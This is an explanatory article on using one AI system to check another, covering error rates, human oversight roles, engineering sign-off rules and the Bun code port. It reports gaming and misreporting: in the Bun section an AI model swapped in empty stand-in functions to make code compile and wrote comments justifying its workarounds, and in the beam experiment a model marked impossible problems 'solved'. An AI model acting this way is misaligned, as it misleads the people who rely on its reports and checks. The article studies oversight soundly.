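# Using One AI System to Check Another: Verification, Disagreement and the Role of Human Experts

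## What it means for one AI to check another

When an AI system produces a calculation, a design or an expert opinion, someone has to decide whether to rely on it. One option is to have another AI system review the work. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs, or "models" for short), which are trained to produce text, including calculations, code and arguments. A checker is any person, model or ordinary program that examines a finished piece of work and accepts or rejects it.

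Developers already routinely use one AI model to check another. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes this as a default method of AI oversight, with models grading benchmarks, filtering training data, supplying the scores from which other models learn, and monitoring systems already in use. At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, a model reviews every proposed change to the company's internal code. By October 2025, the same model was also reviewing more than 100,000 outside changes a day, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). Using a second model is attractive because models write faster than people can read, and it costs little. How much the second model's approval is worth depends first on which model is checking which.

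### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, a model reviews its own answer, either in the same session, where it can see the whole conversation, or in a fresh session, where it sees only the finished work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared the two on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each containing five planted errors. Reviews were scored by F1, which rises when a reviewer finds planted errors and falls when it reports errors that do not exist. Same-session review scored 27.1% and fresh-session review 28.6%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

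Other evidence suggests that models can be worse at correcting an error when it appears in their own output. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier output. The 14 models tested had an average blind spot of about 65%, which means that a model that recovers the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message would do so only 28% of the time when the error is in its own output. These were older models that do not reason at length before answering. Tsui attributes the gap to training data with almost no examples of self-correction, whereas the data used for reasoning models has many.

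A second model can review the work instead, usually one from a different developer, in the hope that it misses different things. Song had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini models review work that Anthropic's Claude had written. A fresh-session review by Claude and a review by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so part of the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one.

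In practice, it can be hard to know whether two AI systems use different models. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks. Many engineering firms' in-house tools are wrappers around the same few commercial models, so a firm that checks one product's output with another may be using the same model twice.

In voting, several models answer the same question and a fixed rule, usually the majority, picks the result. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that consensus among different models beat a single model verifying candidate answers on all seven benchmarks. Extra votes add less information when the models tend to be wrong on the same questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that one panel of nine provided about as much information as two independent votes.

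The remaining arrangement uses a judge, meaning whoever decides between competing answers or arguments. In the most common form, which *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) calls pairwise judging, a model reads two texts and chooses the better one. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026), which describes a system for answering biomedical questions, shows how judging differs from voting. The system's developers replaced majority voting with a separate model that reads all the candidate answers alongside the retrieved evidence, then picks one or writes a new answer from parts of several. Such a judge can choose a minority answer that has better evidence, but it can also reject a correct majority answer, with no further check to catch the mistake.

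### Two kinds of checking error

Judging how well any of these arrangements works requires ground truth, which is the correct answer established by some means other than the checkers under test. Song planted the errors, so their locations were known in advance. In other cases, ground truth comes from reference answers or from an external verifier, a program that tests work by fixed rules, such as a structural solver.

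Judged against ground truth, a checker can fail by accepting wrong work (false acceptance) or rejecting correct work (false rejection). In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured both on medical image questions. Six models answered the questions, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh context, without seeing the reference answers. On average they accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers, and false acceptance was more frequent than false rejection in 27 of 30 combinations of model and dataset. The models were small and freely downloadable, so the figure is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

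A checker's detection rate and false-alarm rate can each mislead badly when reported alone. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models engineering problems to solve. Some were physically impossible, with beams loaded past collapse or disks spun past bursting, and a good answer to these was to decline them. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted all 20 impossible beams in the main set and flagged none of the 38 valid designs. GPT-6-Luna declined 19 of the 20 impossible beams but also flagged 18 of the 38 valid designs. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 caught every impossible design in that set and flagged no valid one.

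The rates are also easy to misread because each has its own denominator. Suppose 100 calculations reach a checker and 10 of them are wrong. If the checker falsely accepts 30% of wrong work and falsely rejects 10% of right work, it accepts 3 of the 10 wrong calculations and flags the other 7, along with 9 right ones. More than half of the calculations it flags are therefore right. Only 3 of the 84 calculations it accepts are wrong, so a user who looks only at accepted work may think the checker is better than it is.

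The right balance between false alarms and missed errors depends on the consequences of each. OpenAI tuned its code reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, accepting that it would miss some bugs, because it reasoned that developers bypass a noisy tool. A false alarm over a floor beam may take an hour of an engineer's time, but accepting a faulty beam can have much worse consequences.

### Three jobs for a person

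Policies on AI often ask for a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to several fields that give the human different roles. In aviation the human prevents harm, in autonomous weapons the human authorises action, and in machine learning the human supplies feedback for training. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes the role of taking part in a decision from that of monitoring the system from outside, even when one employee does both.

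When AI checks AI, the phrase runs together three jobs that need different skills and different amounts of time.

One kind of checking is verifying a result, which means finding out whether a particular piece of work is right. In *AI vs Hand Calculations*, published in Structure magazine, Robert Dowell and Althaf Shajihan gave GPT-5 five structural problems, three attempts at each, and compared its answers with hand calculations. The model often solved a problem correctly on one attempt and got it wrong on another.

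Settling a dispute is a different task, needed only when two answers conflict. Dowell and Shajihan settled theirs by reworking the problem with another hand method. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of questions about Indian financial regulation, used human adjudication alongside two AI judges because either judge could be wrong when they disagreed.

The person's third job is to decide when a checker can be trusted, by looking at its record over many cases and determining what it may pass unaided. This can be difficult. OpenAI hired experienced software engineers to grade its reviewer's comments, and in a talk on the system Trębacz said that even they struggled to tell good comments from bad on code they did not maintain. Trębacz also described dismissing a comment on familiar code as wrong, then finding after an hour of investigation that the comment was correct.

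Verifying results by hand takes more hours as the volume of work grows. Settling disputes takes more work the more often the checkers disagree, and people need to revisit the decision to trust a checker when the model or the type of work changes. An organisation could stop verifying each result by hand and still keep people on the other two jobs, and "human in the loop" would describe it both before and after that change.

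### A beam with two right answers

A beam spans 8 m and carries a uniform load of 10 kN per metre. Two models get the same short description of the beam and are asked for its maximum bending moment, which largely determines how strong the beam has to be. Model A answers 80 kNm and Model B answers 53.3 kNm.

Model A assumed simple supports, which hold the ends up but let them rotate. The total load is 80 kN, so each support carries 40 kN. At the middle of the beam, the support force acts at a distance of 4 m and contributes 160 kNm. The load on that half, also 40 kN, acts in the opposite direction at an average distance of 2 m and subtracts 80 kNm. That leaves 80 kNm, or in general *wL*²/8, where *w* is the load per metre and *L* is the span.

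Model B has assumed fixed ends, built into something so stiff that they cannot rotate, so balancing forces is no longer enough to find the moments. On simple supports, the load would tilt each end by *wL*³/24*EI*, where *EI* is the beam's bending stiffness, and a moment *M* applied at both ends would tilt them back by *ML*/2*EI*. The ends stay level only if these two rotations are equal, which gives *M* = *wL*²/12, or 53.3 kNm at the supports, and leaves 26.7 kNm at mid-span.

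Both calculations are correct. The models disagree because they assume different connections at the ends of the beam, and nobody specified which connection to use. If the designer follows Model B and the ends turn out to be free to rotate, the middle of the beam has to resist 80 kNm when the calculation allowed for 26.7 kNm. If the designer follows Model A and the ends turn out to be restrained, the beam is at less risk, but it transfers moments to columns or walls that Model A's calculation treated as receiving none.

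Self-review does not help here, since each model can recheck its arithmetic and find it sound. A vote among five models would only count how many made each assumption. A judge model given the same short description could pick the more usual reading, though it would do better to decline to choose and ask how the beam's ends are supported. Even a structural solver returns 80 or 53.3 depending on the supports someone enters. The actual supports can be found on a connection drawing or in the existing building. If the beam is still only a design, the connection may not have been decided yet, and someone has to choose it and detail the joint to match. An engineer with the drawing can settle the dispute in a minute, while re-deriving the two formulas could take an afternoon without resolving it.

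The disagreement was useful because it exposed a missing fact. If both models had instead assumed fixed ends and returned 53.3 kNm for a beam on simple supports, the result would have been false agreement, in which two checkers accept the same false claim and neither flags it. The person who settles disputes would never have heard about the error. Someone verifying the result against the drawing would have caught it, and so might an organisation whose earlier tests had shown that its checkers tend to guess support conditions.

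Something similar happened in Yang and Wang's experiment. Their beams ran over a middle support where a stronger and a weaker section met, and the original problem text did not specify which section's strength governs there. Standard theory uses the weaker section, but if the stronger one is used, 14 of the 20 impossible beams become possible. Yang and Wang had computed every collapse load with two separately written solvers that agreed almost perfectly, but both relied on the same reading of the text, so "their algorithmic independence cannot reveal an unstated assumption". Missing information was only part of the problem. When Yang and Wang spelled out the rule and declared the data exact, Claude Opus 5 rejected 5 of the 20 impossible beams, up from none. In 13 of the 15 replies that still accepted an impossible beam, the model wrote that the beam could not carry the load but marked the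 problem "solved" anyway.

### Scalable oversight

AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let a weaker or busier supervisor correctly judge the work of a more capable AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) emphasized making good use of limited human attention while training a model, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) emphasized supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills.

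Much of this research concerns training. Once a system is in use, though, the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes. The engineer with the beam is in this position. Adding an AI overseer doesn't remove the difficulty, because the overseer needs checking too. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists the lack of verification of overseer AIs as a core research gap. One response, in *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026), is to have the supervisor judge only the few decisions against which a system can check everything else. An engineer who could never follow ten thousand lines of calculation can still say whether the ends of a beam are free to rotate, if the question comes up.

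### Four views and what divides them

People disagree on how far to trust one AI's check of another. Some think a qualified person must check the work. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models*, for instance, requires a chartered or licensed engineer to check issued work and accept responsibility for it. Others think a second AI's check is enough for most work and that people should check only the exceptions. A third group would rely on a calculation, test or proof wherever one is available, rather than on the opinion of a person or an AI. A fourth hopes that AI debate and critique, in which models argue against each other or point out flaws, will help a weaker judge decide well.

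These views rest partly on values, such as who should answer for a collapsed floor, but much of the disagreement is over facts. Agreement between two AI systems is stronger evidence if they seldom make the same mistakes. It also matters how many errors AI checkers catch in real expert work, and how many people catch when they check AI's work, since a rule requiring human checks works only if people notice the errors. Other factual questions are whether a third system, a vote or a discussion can settle a disagreement between two systems, and whether debate and critique make judges more accurate in experiments or only more confident. There is also the question of how to tell whether an AI checker is reliable when no one knows the right answer.

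## The view that a qualified person must check the work

Professional engineering bodies generally accept that engineers will use AI, but they do not accept an AI's approval as a substitute for a check by a qualified engineer. In their view, whoever signs engineering work must understand it and answer for it, whether it was done with a structural analysis program or an LLM.

They argue that models are not competent enough, do not know the site, and are not independent of the designer's tools, and that nobody can hold them to account. Better models would weaken some of these arguments much more than others.

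### The Institution of Structural Engineers' guidance

In May 2026 the Institution of Structural Engineers, a UK professional body, published Calum Lockhart's *Calculation models*, a guide to using software for engineering calculations. In a companion page on LLMs, the Institution notes speculation that models could confirm a design is correct without human review, and strongly discourages using them this way. It says LLMs cannot currently be relied on as independent checkers because they lack the "experience, judgment, and contextual understanding" to recognise subtle but serious errors.

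A designer may still ask a model to look for omissions or inconsistencies in the designer's reasoning, but this is part of preparing the work and cannot count as the required check. Once the designer issues the work for review, a competent chartered or licensed engineer must check it and accept responsibility for its correctness.

The Institution tells checking engineers to treat a model's work as they would a graduate's. They should know the calculation process well enough to see whether the model followed it correctly. Engineers who put design questions to a model should keep the design code at hand, because models often invent equations. The Institution also advises them to ask the model only to set out the steps, and to leave the calculations to a person.

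For larger or more complex structures, the designer must record which LLM they used, and the checker may not use that LLM or any tool built on the same underlying model. To comply, a firm has to find out which commercial model its in-house tools run on. The Institution applies this rule to the two higher check categories in the UK's Design Manual for Roads and Bridges.

### The UK's four check categories

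The categories appear in National Highways' *CG 300 Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), the part of the manual on approving bridges and similar structures. The details here come from version 0.2.1, which National Highways has since replaced.

The system grew out of a series of bridge collapses during construction in Australia, Wales, Germany and Austria in the early 1970s. After the Merrison Report that followed, the UK's transport ministry continued to examine design criteria and methods, but it required a certificate of independent check instead of examining the calculations.

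| Category | Typical structures | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Single spans under 5 m | Another engineer, who may be from the design team |
| 1 | Most single spans from 5 m to under 20 m | Another engineer, who may be from the design team |
| 2 | Structures that fit none of the other categories | A separate check team, which may be from the same organisation |
| 3 | Complex structures, including any with a span over 50 m, movable bridges and novel designs | A check team from a separate organisation, which the approval authority must accept |

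The category depends on the consequences of failure, the complexity of the design and its cost over the structure's life. An ordinary road bridge with the same 8 m span as the beam described earlier would normally fall in category 1, so a colleague of the designer could check it.

The checker must build separate analytical models. The two sides may not exchange calculation sheets, but they may consult each other to see whether their results are comparable. National Highways does not expressly require different software, but it makes the checker responsible for the accuracy of every program used in the check. The Institution goes further. It reads categories 2 and 3 as requiring independence in "tooling" and bars a shared model.

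Before detailed design begins, the designer normally writes an "approval in principle", which records the criteria the design will follow. The checker and the technical approval authority, the organisation that approves the proposal, must both agree to it. At this stage they can settle questions such as whether a beam's ends can rotate. But if everyone agrees to a wrong assumption, two independent calculations can both repeat it, unless the checker later questions it.

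If the designer and checker cannot resolve a disagreement, they must notify the approval authority immediately. The authority rules on differences over the approval in principle but does not review calculations. Its approval does not relieve the designer or the checker of responsibility.

### Case 24-2 and responsible charge

US engineering bodies frame the issue around "responsible charge", which means that a licensed engineer actively directs the work and is personally answerable for it. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) applied this idea to AI in a decision by its Board of Ethical Review, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-2).

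The case concerns "Engineer A", an experienced environmental engineer whose mentor had recently retired. A client wanted a report on a groundwater contaminant, along with plans and specifications for changing the groundwater infrastructure at a site that Engineer A had been observing for over a year. Engineer A used AI to draft both.

Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrasing. The client found it satisfactory apart from minor edits. Engineer A gave the plans only a cursory review and made a few adjustments for site conditions. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

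The Board accepted that the report had remained under Engineer A's direction and control, and compared the checking to what an engineer would do with an intern's draft. But it faulted Engineer A for putting the client's private information into an open AI tool without permission and for not citing technical sources. The Board held that using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself, but that Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge before sealing them and giving them to the client. It found no general duty to tell the client about the use of AI, though it advised engineers to consider doing so when AI plays a large part.

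In its position statement *Responsible Charge*, NSPE expects the engineer to be engaged "from conception to completion". Reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them, however thoroughly, does not meet its definition of responsible charge if the engineer was not involved in the design.

Early involvement would matter for the 8 m beam because an engineer directing the work from the start could ask about the connection before the model assumes one. The Board describes a similar process for AI, in which the engineer sets the guidelines and constraints, challenges the tool's recommendations, and accepts the result only after understanding it.

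State licensing law can impose similar duties. North Carolina's rule, as published by Justia, requires the licensee to have authority to change or reject both work in progress and the finished product, and to be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. The licensee also has the burden of showing responsible charge.

Case 24-2 leaves unclear how much early involvement is enough. Engineer A supplied the information for both the report and the plans, and AI produced the first draft of each. The main difference the Board identified was how carefully Engineer A checked the results. The Board also treated the errors in the plans as evidence of poor review, so the case offers little guidance on how to judge a careful review that misses an error.

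The definition seems to rule out one form of AI checking, in which one model produces the drawings, another approves them and an engineer seals them without having taken part in the design. The second model's approval does not put the engineer in responsible charge. In an earlier case, NSPE called an unethical form of sealing drawings "plan-stamping".

### Support beyond the two institutions

The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) draws on interviews with 21 people from engineering firms, public infrastructure owners, technology vendors, AI consultancies, licensing bodies, and the insurance and legal professions. The institute is the research arm of a US association of engineering companies. Interviewees in every group said that engineers remain responsible for the work they deliver. Licensing officials added that responsible charge requires engineers to be involved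 throughout the work and to know enough to evaluate an AI's analysis independently.

The institute chose its participants deliberately and says the interviews do not measure how common these opinions are across the profession. Engineering firms also benefit from rules that require engineers, so the agreement of insurers and public clients is stronger evidence. But clients may care more about results than who does the checking. One public infrastructure owner did not mind whether firms used AI and said, "I care whether the answer is right." An owner who meant that literally might accept an AI checker if it had a better record than a human one.

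In July 2026, Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering organisations, issued *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*. In it, Cortis, Edman and colleagues write that the authority to sign off work is personal and that engineers cannot delegate it to tools. They say engineers should approve only work that they understand well enough and can justify.

The amount of checking they recommend depends on the risk. Formatting text or summarising non-critical information needs only a basic review. A preliminary analysis needs a competent engineer to compare it with known data, calculations or standards. Anything that influences design decisions, safety-critical parts or formal sign-off needs formal verification and independent review, so an AI could not give the final approval on a beam.

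### Are models competent enough?

The Institution's case against letting models calculate rests on weak evidence. The Institution asked ChatGPT (GPT-4) how reliable LLMs are at calculations, then verified and edited the answer, which is dated June 2025. The answer listed arithmetic mistakes, invented formulas and clauses, and misused units. A model's account of its own weaknesses is poor evidence even about that model, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4. The same answer listed writing code to perform calculations among LLMs' strengths, and a model that does this can avoid relying on its own arithmetic.

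Newer models have also improved at recognising when a design cannot work. In the impossible-beam experiment described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 caught the impossible beams that the older Opus 4.8 had accepted. The experiment tested how models solve problems, not how well they check someone else's work, but it shows how quickly a judgment about their competence can go out of date.

The Institution's broader concern about judgment does not depend on arithmetic. Claude Opus 5 marked problems "solved" after finding that the beam was too weak. Better arithmetic would not have prevented this, though a better model might avoid it. The Institution says only that LLMs cannot "currently" be relied on, so it leaves open that they may become good enough.

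The ACEC Research Institute argues that better AI will make engineering review more important, because the remaining errors will be subtler and the work around them more persuasive. That may be right, but subtle errors are harder for people to find too, and even experienced reviewers miss some errors. The argument supports more skilled checking, but it doesn't show that a person would do it better than a model.

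### Do they know the site?

The calculation doesn't contain everything a checker needs to know. A connection may differ from the drawing, or a wall may have deteriorated since the last survey. CROSS's *Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures* (2022), from a UK scheme that publishes reports of structural safety concerns, discusses the need for the original design engineer to inspect the site regularly. A more capable model may be better at noticing missing information, but it cannot deduce the condition of a wall that nobody has inspected.

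This argument therefore still holds if AI systems get better at reasoning. But it does not always favour a human checker, because an engineer reviewing documents in an office may never have seen the site either. A category 3 checker from another organisation may know less about the site than the designer. Firms can also give a model drawings, photographs and ground investigation reports. The missing safety features in Case 24-2 were a matter of local regulations, which someone could have given the software.

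There is still a strong reason for someone to establish the facts on site and confirm that the design matches them. That person does not need to recheck every calculation.

### Are they independent?

Engineers had reason to worry about shared tools long before LLMs. ICE, the UK's Institution of Civil Engineers, describes a 2016 case in which a building control officer noticed a recurring calculation error caused by a flaw in the design software. CROSS (2026) describes a steel section with incorrect properties in structural analysis software. If the designer and the checker both rely on such an entry, they can get the same wrong answer.

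Using the same model to design and to check creates a similar problem. If the model improves, it will make fewer mistakes, but it may still make the same ones in both roles. The Institution's ban on a shared underlying model deals with the clearest case, but different models can make the same mistakes. The ban applies only to categories 2 and 3, so the designer and checker of a small bridge could consult the same model without breaking the rule.

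Human checkers are not fully independent either. They learn from similar textbooks, follow the same codes and often use the same programs. A person probably still differs from a model in more ways than two models differ from each other, which is a good reason to include a human checker. Much of that benefit disappears if the person relies on an LLM to do the check.

Known failures support independent checking more clearly than they support human checking. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *What we're learning from CROSS* describes a concrete slab built with less than half the reinforcement it needed. The slab cracked and required significant strengthening. Nobody had checked the computer model or its results, done basic hand calculations or independently reviewed the model. An experienced engineer might have caught the mistake, but a separate calculation might have caught it too.

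### Who answers for the verdict?

The argument from accountability does not depend on how accurate models are. If a structure fails, a licensing board can discipline the engineer who took responsibility for it, but the sanctions it can impose make no sense for a model. In North Carolina, for example, the board can restrict an engineer's area of practice or require further education or re-examination, according to the state transport department's ethics training slides (NCDOT, 2026).

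One reason to require an engineer's signature, even when a model is the more accurate checker, is that the engineer who signs is answerable for missed errors. Suppose an engineer misses 20% of the errors in a set of calculations and a model misses 10%. The model still misses some errors, and its greater accuracy does not make anyone answerable for them.

A qualified person who must check the work can still use a model to help. An engineer could direct the design, use the more accurate model to search for errors, investigate what it finds and then sign the design. The ACEC Research Institute suggests that, as AI use spreads, firms may have to explain why they did or did not use AI-assisted review.

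A signature offers little protection if the engineer does not understand the work. It gives the client someone to blame, but it makes the structure safer only if the prospect of blame leads the engineer to refuse work they cannot justify. The rules on responsible charge and the advice from Cortis and colleagues therefore make approval depend on understanding the work. As a result, a firm can issue AI-produced work only as fast as its engineers can understand it, which removes much of the time saving that makes AI checking attractive.

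Law and contracts could assign some of this responsibility differently. National Highways already defines the checker as an organisation, although named people must sign its certificates. A firm could accept liability for its AI checker's verdicts and buy insurance against mistakes. That might compensate a client after a failure, but it would not provide an engineer who could explain why the design was acceptable. Better models will not settle whether compensation is enough, because that is partly a question of values.

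The requirement also depends on a continuing supply of engineers who can check the work. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* warns that firms may deskill younger engineers by giving AI the tasks that graduates used to do. It suggests keeping such tools from the most junior engineers until they have shown that they understand the process themselves.

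## The view that a second AI is check enough for most work

People who favour automated cross-checking think that, for most work, it isn't worth waiting for an engineer to understand everything. They argue that AI already produces more than people can read, that finding a flaw is often easier than doing the work, and that a second model costs little and catches errors the first one missed. People also miss errors, and many skip the check, so an AI checker only has to be better than the checking that would otherwise happen.

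### Cross-model review in software

Some software developers already work this way. In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) writes "I don't read code anymore" and urges other developers to stop too, unless an error in their code could threaten lives.

Bronsdon begins by setting a task and its constraints. An agent, meaning a model that can edit files and run programs by itself, writes the code and runs inexpensive automated checks, such as tests. If the code passes, a model from a different developer reviews it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol might review code written by Claude Opus 5.5. A "team lead" model then verifies the reviewer's findings, reruns the checks on the final version and decides whether the code is ready. Bronsdon asks the team lead about exceptions and makes the decisions that need human judgment.

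The team lead, which makes the final decision, is usually Opus 5.5. When Opus 5.5 also wrote the code, the same model writes the code and decides whether to accept it, which weakens the independence the outside review was meant to provide. Bronsdon has also consulted for one of the companies whose services the process uses, and the post describes the process without reporting a controlled test of it.

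### What checked the Bun port

A much larger project shows more clearly what each kind of check can do. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of websites. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes translating its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner was the only engineer running the project, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Anthropic makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner.

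Four things checked the work:

- **The Rust compiler**, which turns code into a working program and refuses code that breaks the language's rules. At one stage it reported about 16,000 errors, which Claude then worked through.
- **Bun's existing tests**, which contain more than a million individual checks. They are written in a third language, so Sumner could run them unchanged on the new version.
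- **Two Claude reviewers for each change**, working in separate sessions from the Claude that wrote it. Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong and find out why.
- **Sumner**, who read the reviewers' output to see whether they were catching real discrepancies, compared much of the old and new code side by side, and confirmed that the tests were actually running.

The reviewers caught some errors that the compiler could not. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to a library that would release it later, but also released it immediately. The program could have crashed when the library tried to use the memory.

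Sumner's supervision mattered too. When asked to make everything compile, Claude began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which compiled but did nothing. It also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject code that needed such comments, and the problem stopped within hours. Deciding what a checker can be trusted to pass is the third human job described earlier, and Sumner did it while reading only part of the code.

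All the tests passed on all six platforms before Sumner merged the new version, and nobody had skipped or deleted any. Even so, the port is known to have broken 19 things that had worked before. In one case, Claude had left a placeholder number in the code, marked as temporary in a comment. The placeholder cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the limit. The team has since fixed all 19, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

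The port is good evidence that one engineer can supervise far more AI-written code than anyone could read closely, but weaker evidence that a second AI is check enough. Sumner gives examples of what the reviewers caught but no count, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed beyond the compiler and the tests. The task also suited automated checking unusually well, because a working version of the program and a huge set of tests already existed. Willison (2026), an independent developer, called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", and it was much more elaborate than pasting one chatbot's answer into another.

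### Is there too much to read?

At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines of Bun's new code a minute, and the finished change added just over a million lines. Someone reading 500 lines an hour would need about 2,000 hours to read it all, roughly a year of full-time work.

That makes a full human reading impractical, but it doesn't show that the unread work is good. A firm could also choose to produce less. The argument from volume would fail if the harm from missed errors outweighed the value of the extra output. It would also be much weaker if people needed to judge only a few key decisions, as in the approach to scalable oversight described earlier.

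### Is checking easier than doing?

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check 83 and 97 with one multiplication. Similarly, an engineer who knows how a beam is supported can check its bending moment in a minute, while choosing a good beam means comparing many options.

Rejecting work is easier than accepting it, though. A checker can reject a design after finding one serious flaw, but to accept it, the checker has to be confident that there are none, including omissions. In the NSPE ethics case, the plans lacked safety features required by local regulations. A checker had to know what the plans should have included to notice that anything was missing.

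Checking can also take longer than writing. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an outside account of the Bun project, says the first draft took about two days. Most of the other nine days were spent getting the code to compile and pass its tests. Much of that time went to repairs, but the checks showed what needed repairing.

This premise would fail for expert work if models turned out to be much worse at finding errors, especially omissions, than at producing the work.

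### Does a second check cost little?

Writing and reviewing the whole Bun port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do it by hand.

For smaller jobs the price of the model hardly matters, and most of the cost comes from people investigating what it flags. Take the earlier example of 100 calculations, 10 of them wrong, and a checker that flags 7 of the wrong ones and 9 of the right ones. Suppose each AI check costs £0.10 and a person can settle each flag correctly for £50. The total is £810, of which the model accounts for only £10. Suppose also that a person could check all 100 calculations for £5,000 and would catch 8 of the 10 errors. The best choice then depends on how much a missed error costs:

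| Cost of each missed error | No check | AI check, person investigates flags | Person checks everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| £200 | £2,000 | £1,410 | £5,400 |
| £1,000 | £10,000 | £3,810 | £7,000 |
| £10,000 | £100,000 | £30,810 | £25,000 |

With these invented figures, the AI check is cheaper than the full human check as long as a missed error costs less than about £4,200. Above that, catching the one extra error that the person finds saves more money than the AI check saves in time. The cost argument would fail if AI checkers raised so many false alarms that investigating them took as long as checking everything, or if they missed the expensive errors.

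### Do different models notice different things?

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of errors get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 20% still get through. The case for cross-checking depends on real models' misses being nearly unrelated.

Bronsdon uses different model families to reduce shared blind spots, but concedes that they can still make the same mistake. The Bun port doesn't show whether mixing families helps, because Claude reviewed Claude's work. The case for mixing them would fail if leading models' errors were highly correlated, especially if the correlation were highest on the subtle errors that people most need help with. A second model could still help by being the stronger reviewer, as may have happened in Song's experiment.

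### What checking would otherwise take place?

Supporters of AI checking often complain that people hold it to an unfair standard. Fortune (2026) quotes one as saying that if AI were wrong 1% of the time and people 10%, everyone would still focus on the AI's mistakes. Those numbers are hypothetical, but it is reasonable to ask for the comparison. If nobody was going to hire a careful expert with plenty of time, AI checking shouldn't be measured against one.

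Surveys suggest that people don't consistently check much of the AI output they use. *UK marketers fail to check AI outputs, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) reports that only 27% of 75 senior UK marketing leaders always review AI output before using it, and 12% rarely or almost never do. In a Clear Spark Digital survey of more than 2,000 Americans, reported by the Miami Herald, 17% said they always verify information from AI. Thorough checking can also take up the time AI was meant to save. Onrec describes a survey of 1,000 business decision-makers in which 20% said they redo some or all of a task by hand to verify it.

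These surveys rely on self-reports and cover everyday office work. UK highway bridges are different because the rules already require a second engineer to check the design and sign a certificate. An AI checker that is better than no check might still be much worse than that engineer.

Business leaders have also started using one AI to check another, according to *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026). The article reports on a survey of UK business leaders by the research company GWI, in which 81% used AI as an everyday tool and 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. As a result, 26% reported financial losses and 35% reported customer complaints.

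Woollacott's headline calls the practice "an accident waiting to happen", but the 56% figure cannot show whether cross-checking helps, because it does not separate insights a second AI had checked from those nobody had checked. It also counts someone who made one bad decision in a year the same as someone who made one every week, and there is no matching figure for decisions based on bad advice from people. The survey shows that wrong AI output often reaches important decisions with the checking businesses do now.

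The fair-comparison argument would fail in any field where people who do check catch many more errors than AI checkers. It would also fail if AI approval led people to skip checks they would have made, since the AI would then be replacing human checking instead of covering work that no one would have checked.

### Where its supporters would limit it

The more careful supporters do not want AI to check everything. Bronsdon makes an exception for life-threatening code, and the cost table shows why a limit based on stakes is needed.

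It also matters whether people can undo a mistake. Sumner merged the new version of Bun before he was confident enough to release it, and offered users a test version first. When regressions appeared, the team could fix them and send out new code. An engineering firm has similar freedom while comparing early design options, but much less once a contractor has poured the concrete. Cortis and colleagues would still have a competent engineer check a preliminary analysis. A supporter of AI checking could reply that a later check will catch any serious error before construction, but this works only if that check re-examines the early assumptions.

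Quick tests make the arrangement safer because they do not depend on another model's opinion. Bronsdon runs them before asking for a review, and says another developer, Anush Elangovan, decides what the tests must show before any agent starts writing. For a beam, the equivalent might be a structural solver and a list of load cases the design must withstand.

The remaining condition is that disputes, such as the one over the 8 m beam, go to a person. When both models agree on a wrong answer, there is no dispute to send, so escalation protects against errors only when the models disagree or one of them flags its answer as uncertain.

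Someone also has to decide which work meets these conditions, and the stakes are not always obvious at the time. A rough load estimate is harmless in an early cost study, but can become dangerous if another engineer later copies it into the final design. A firm that lets AI approve the estimate for the cost study needs to make sure someone checks it again before anyone uses it in the design.

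## The view that calculation, testing or proof should decide

When a fixed procedure can settle whether a piece of work is right, some researchers and developers would run it and give no weight to anyone's opinion, whether a model's or an expert's. They think this often removes the need to choose between a human checker and an AI one. On this view, a model can produce the work by any method, as long as the result passes a check by a structural solver, a test suite or a proof checker.

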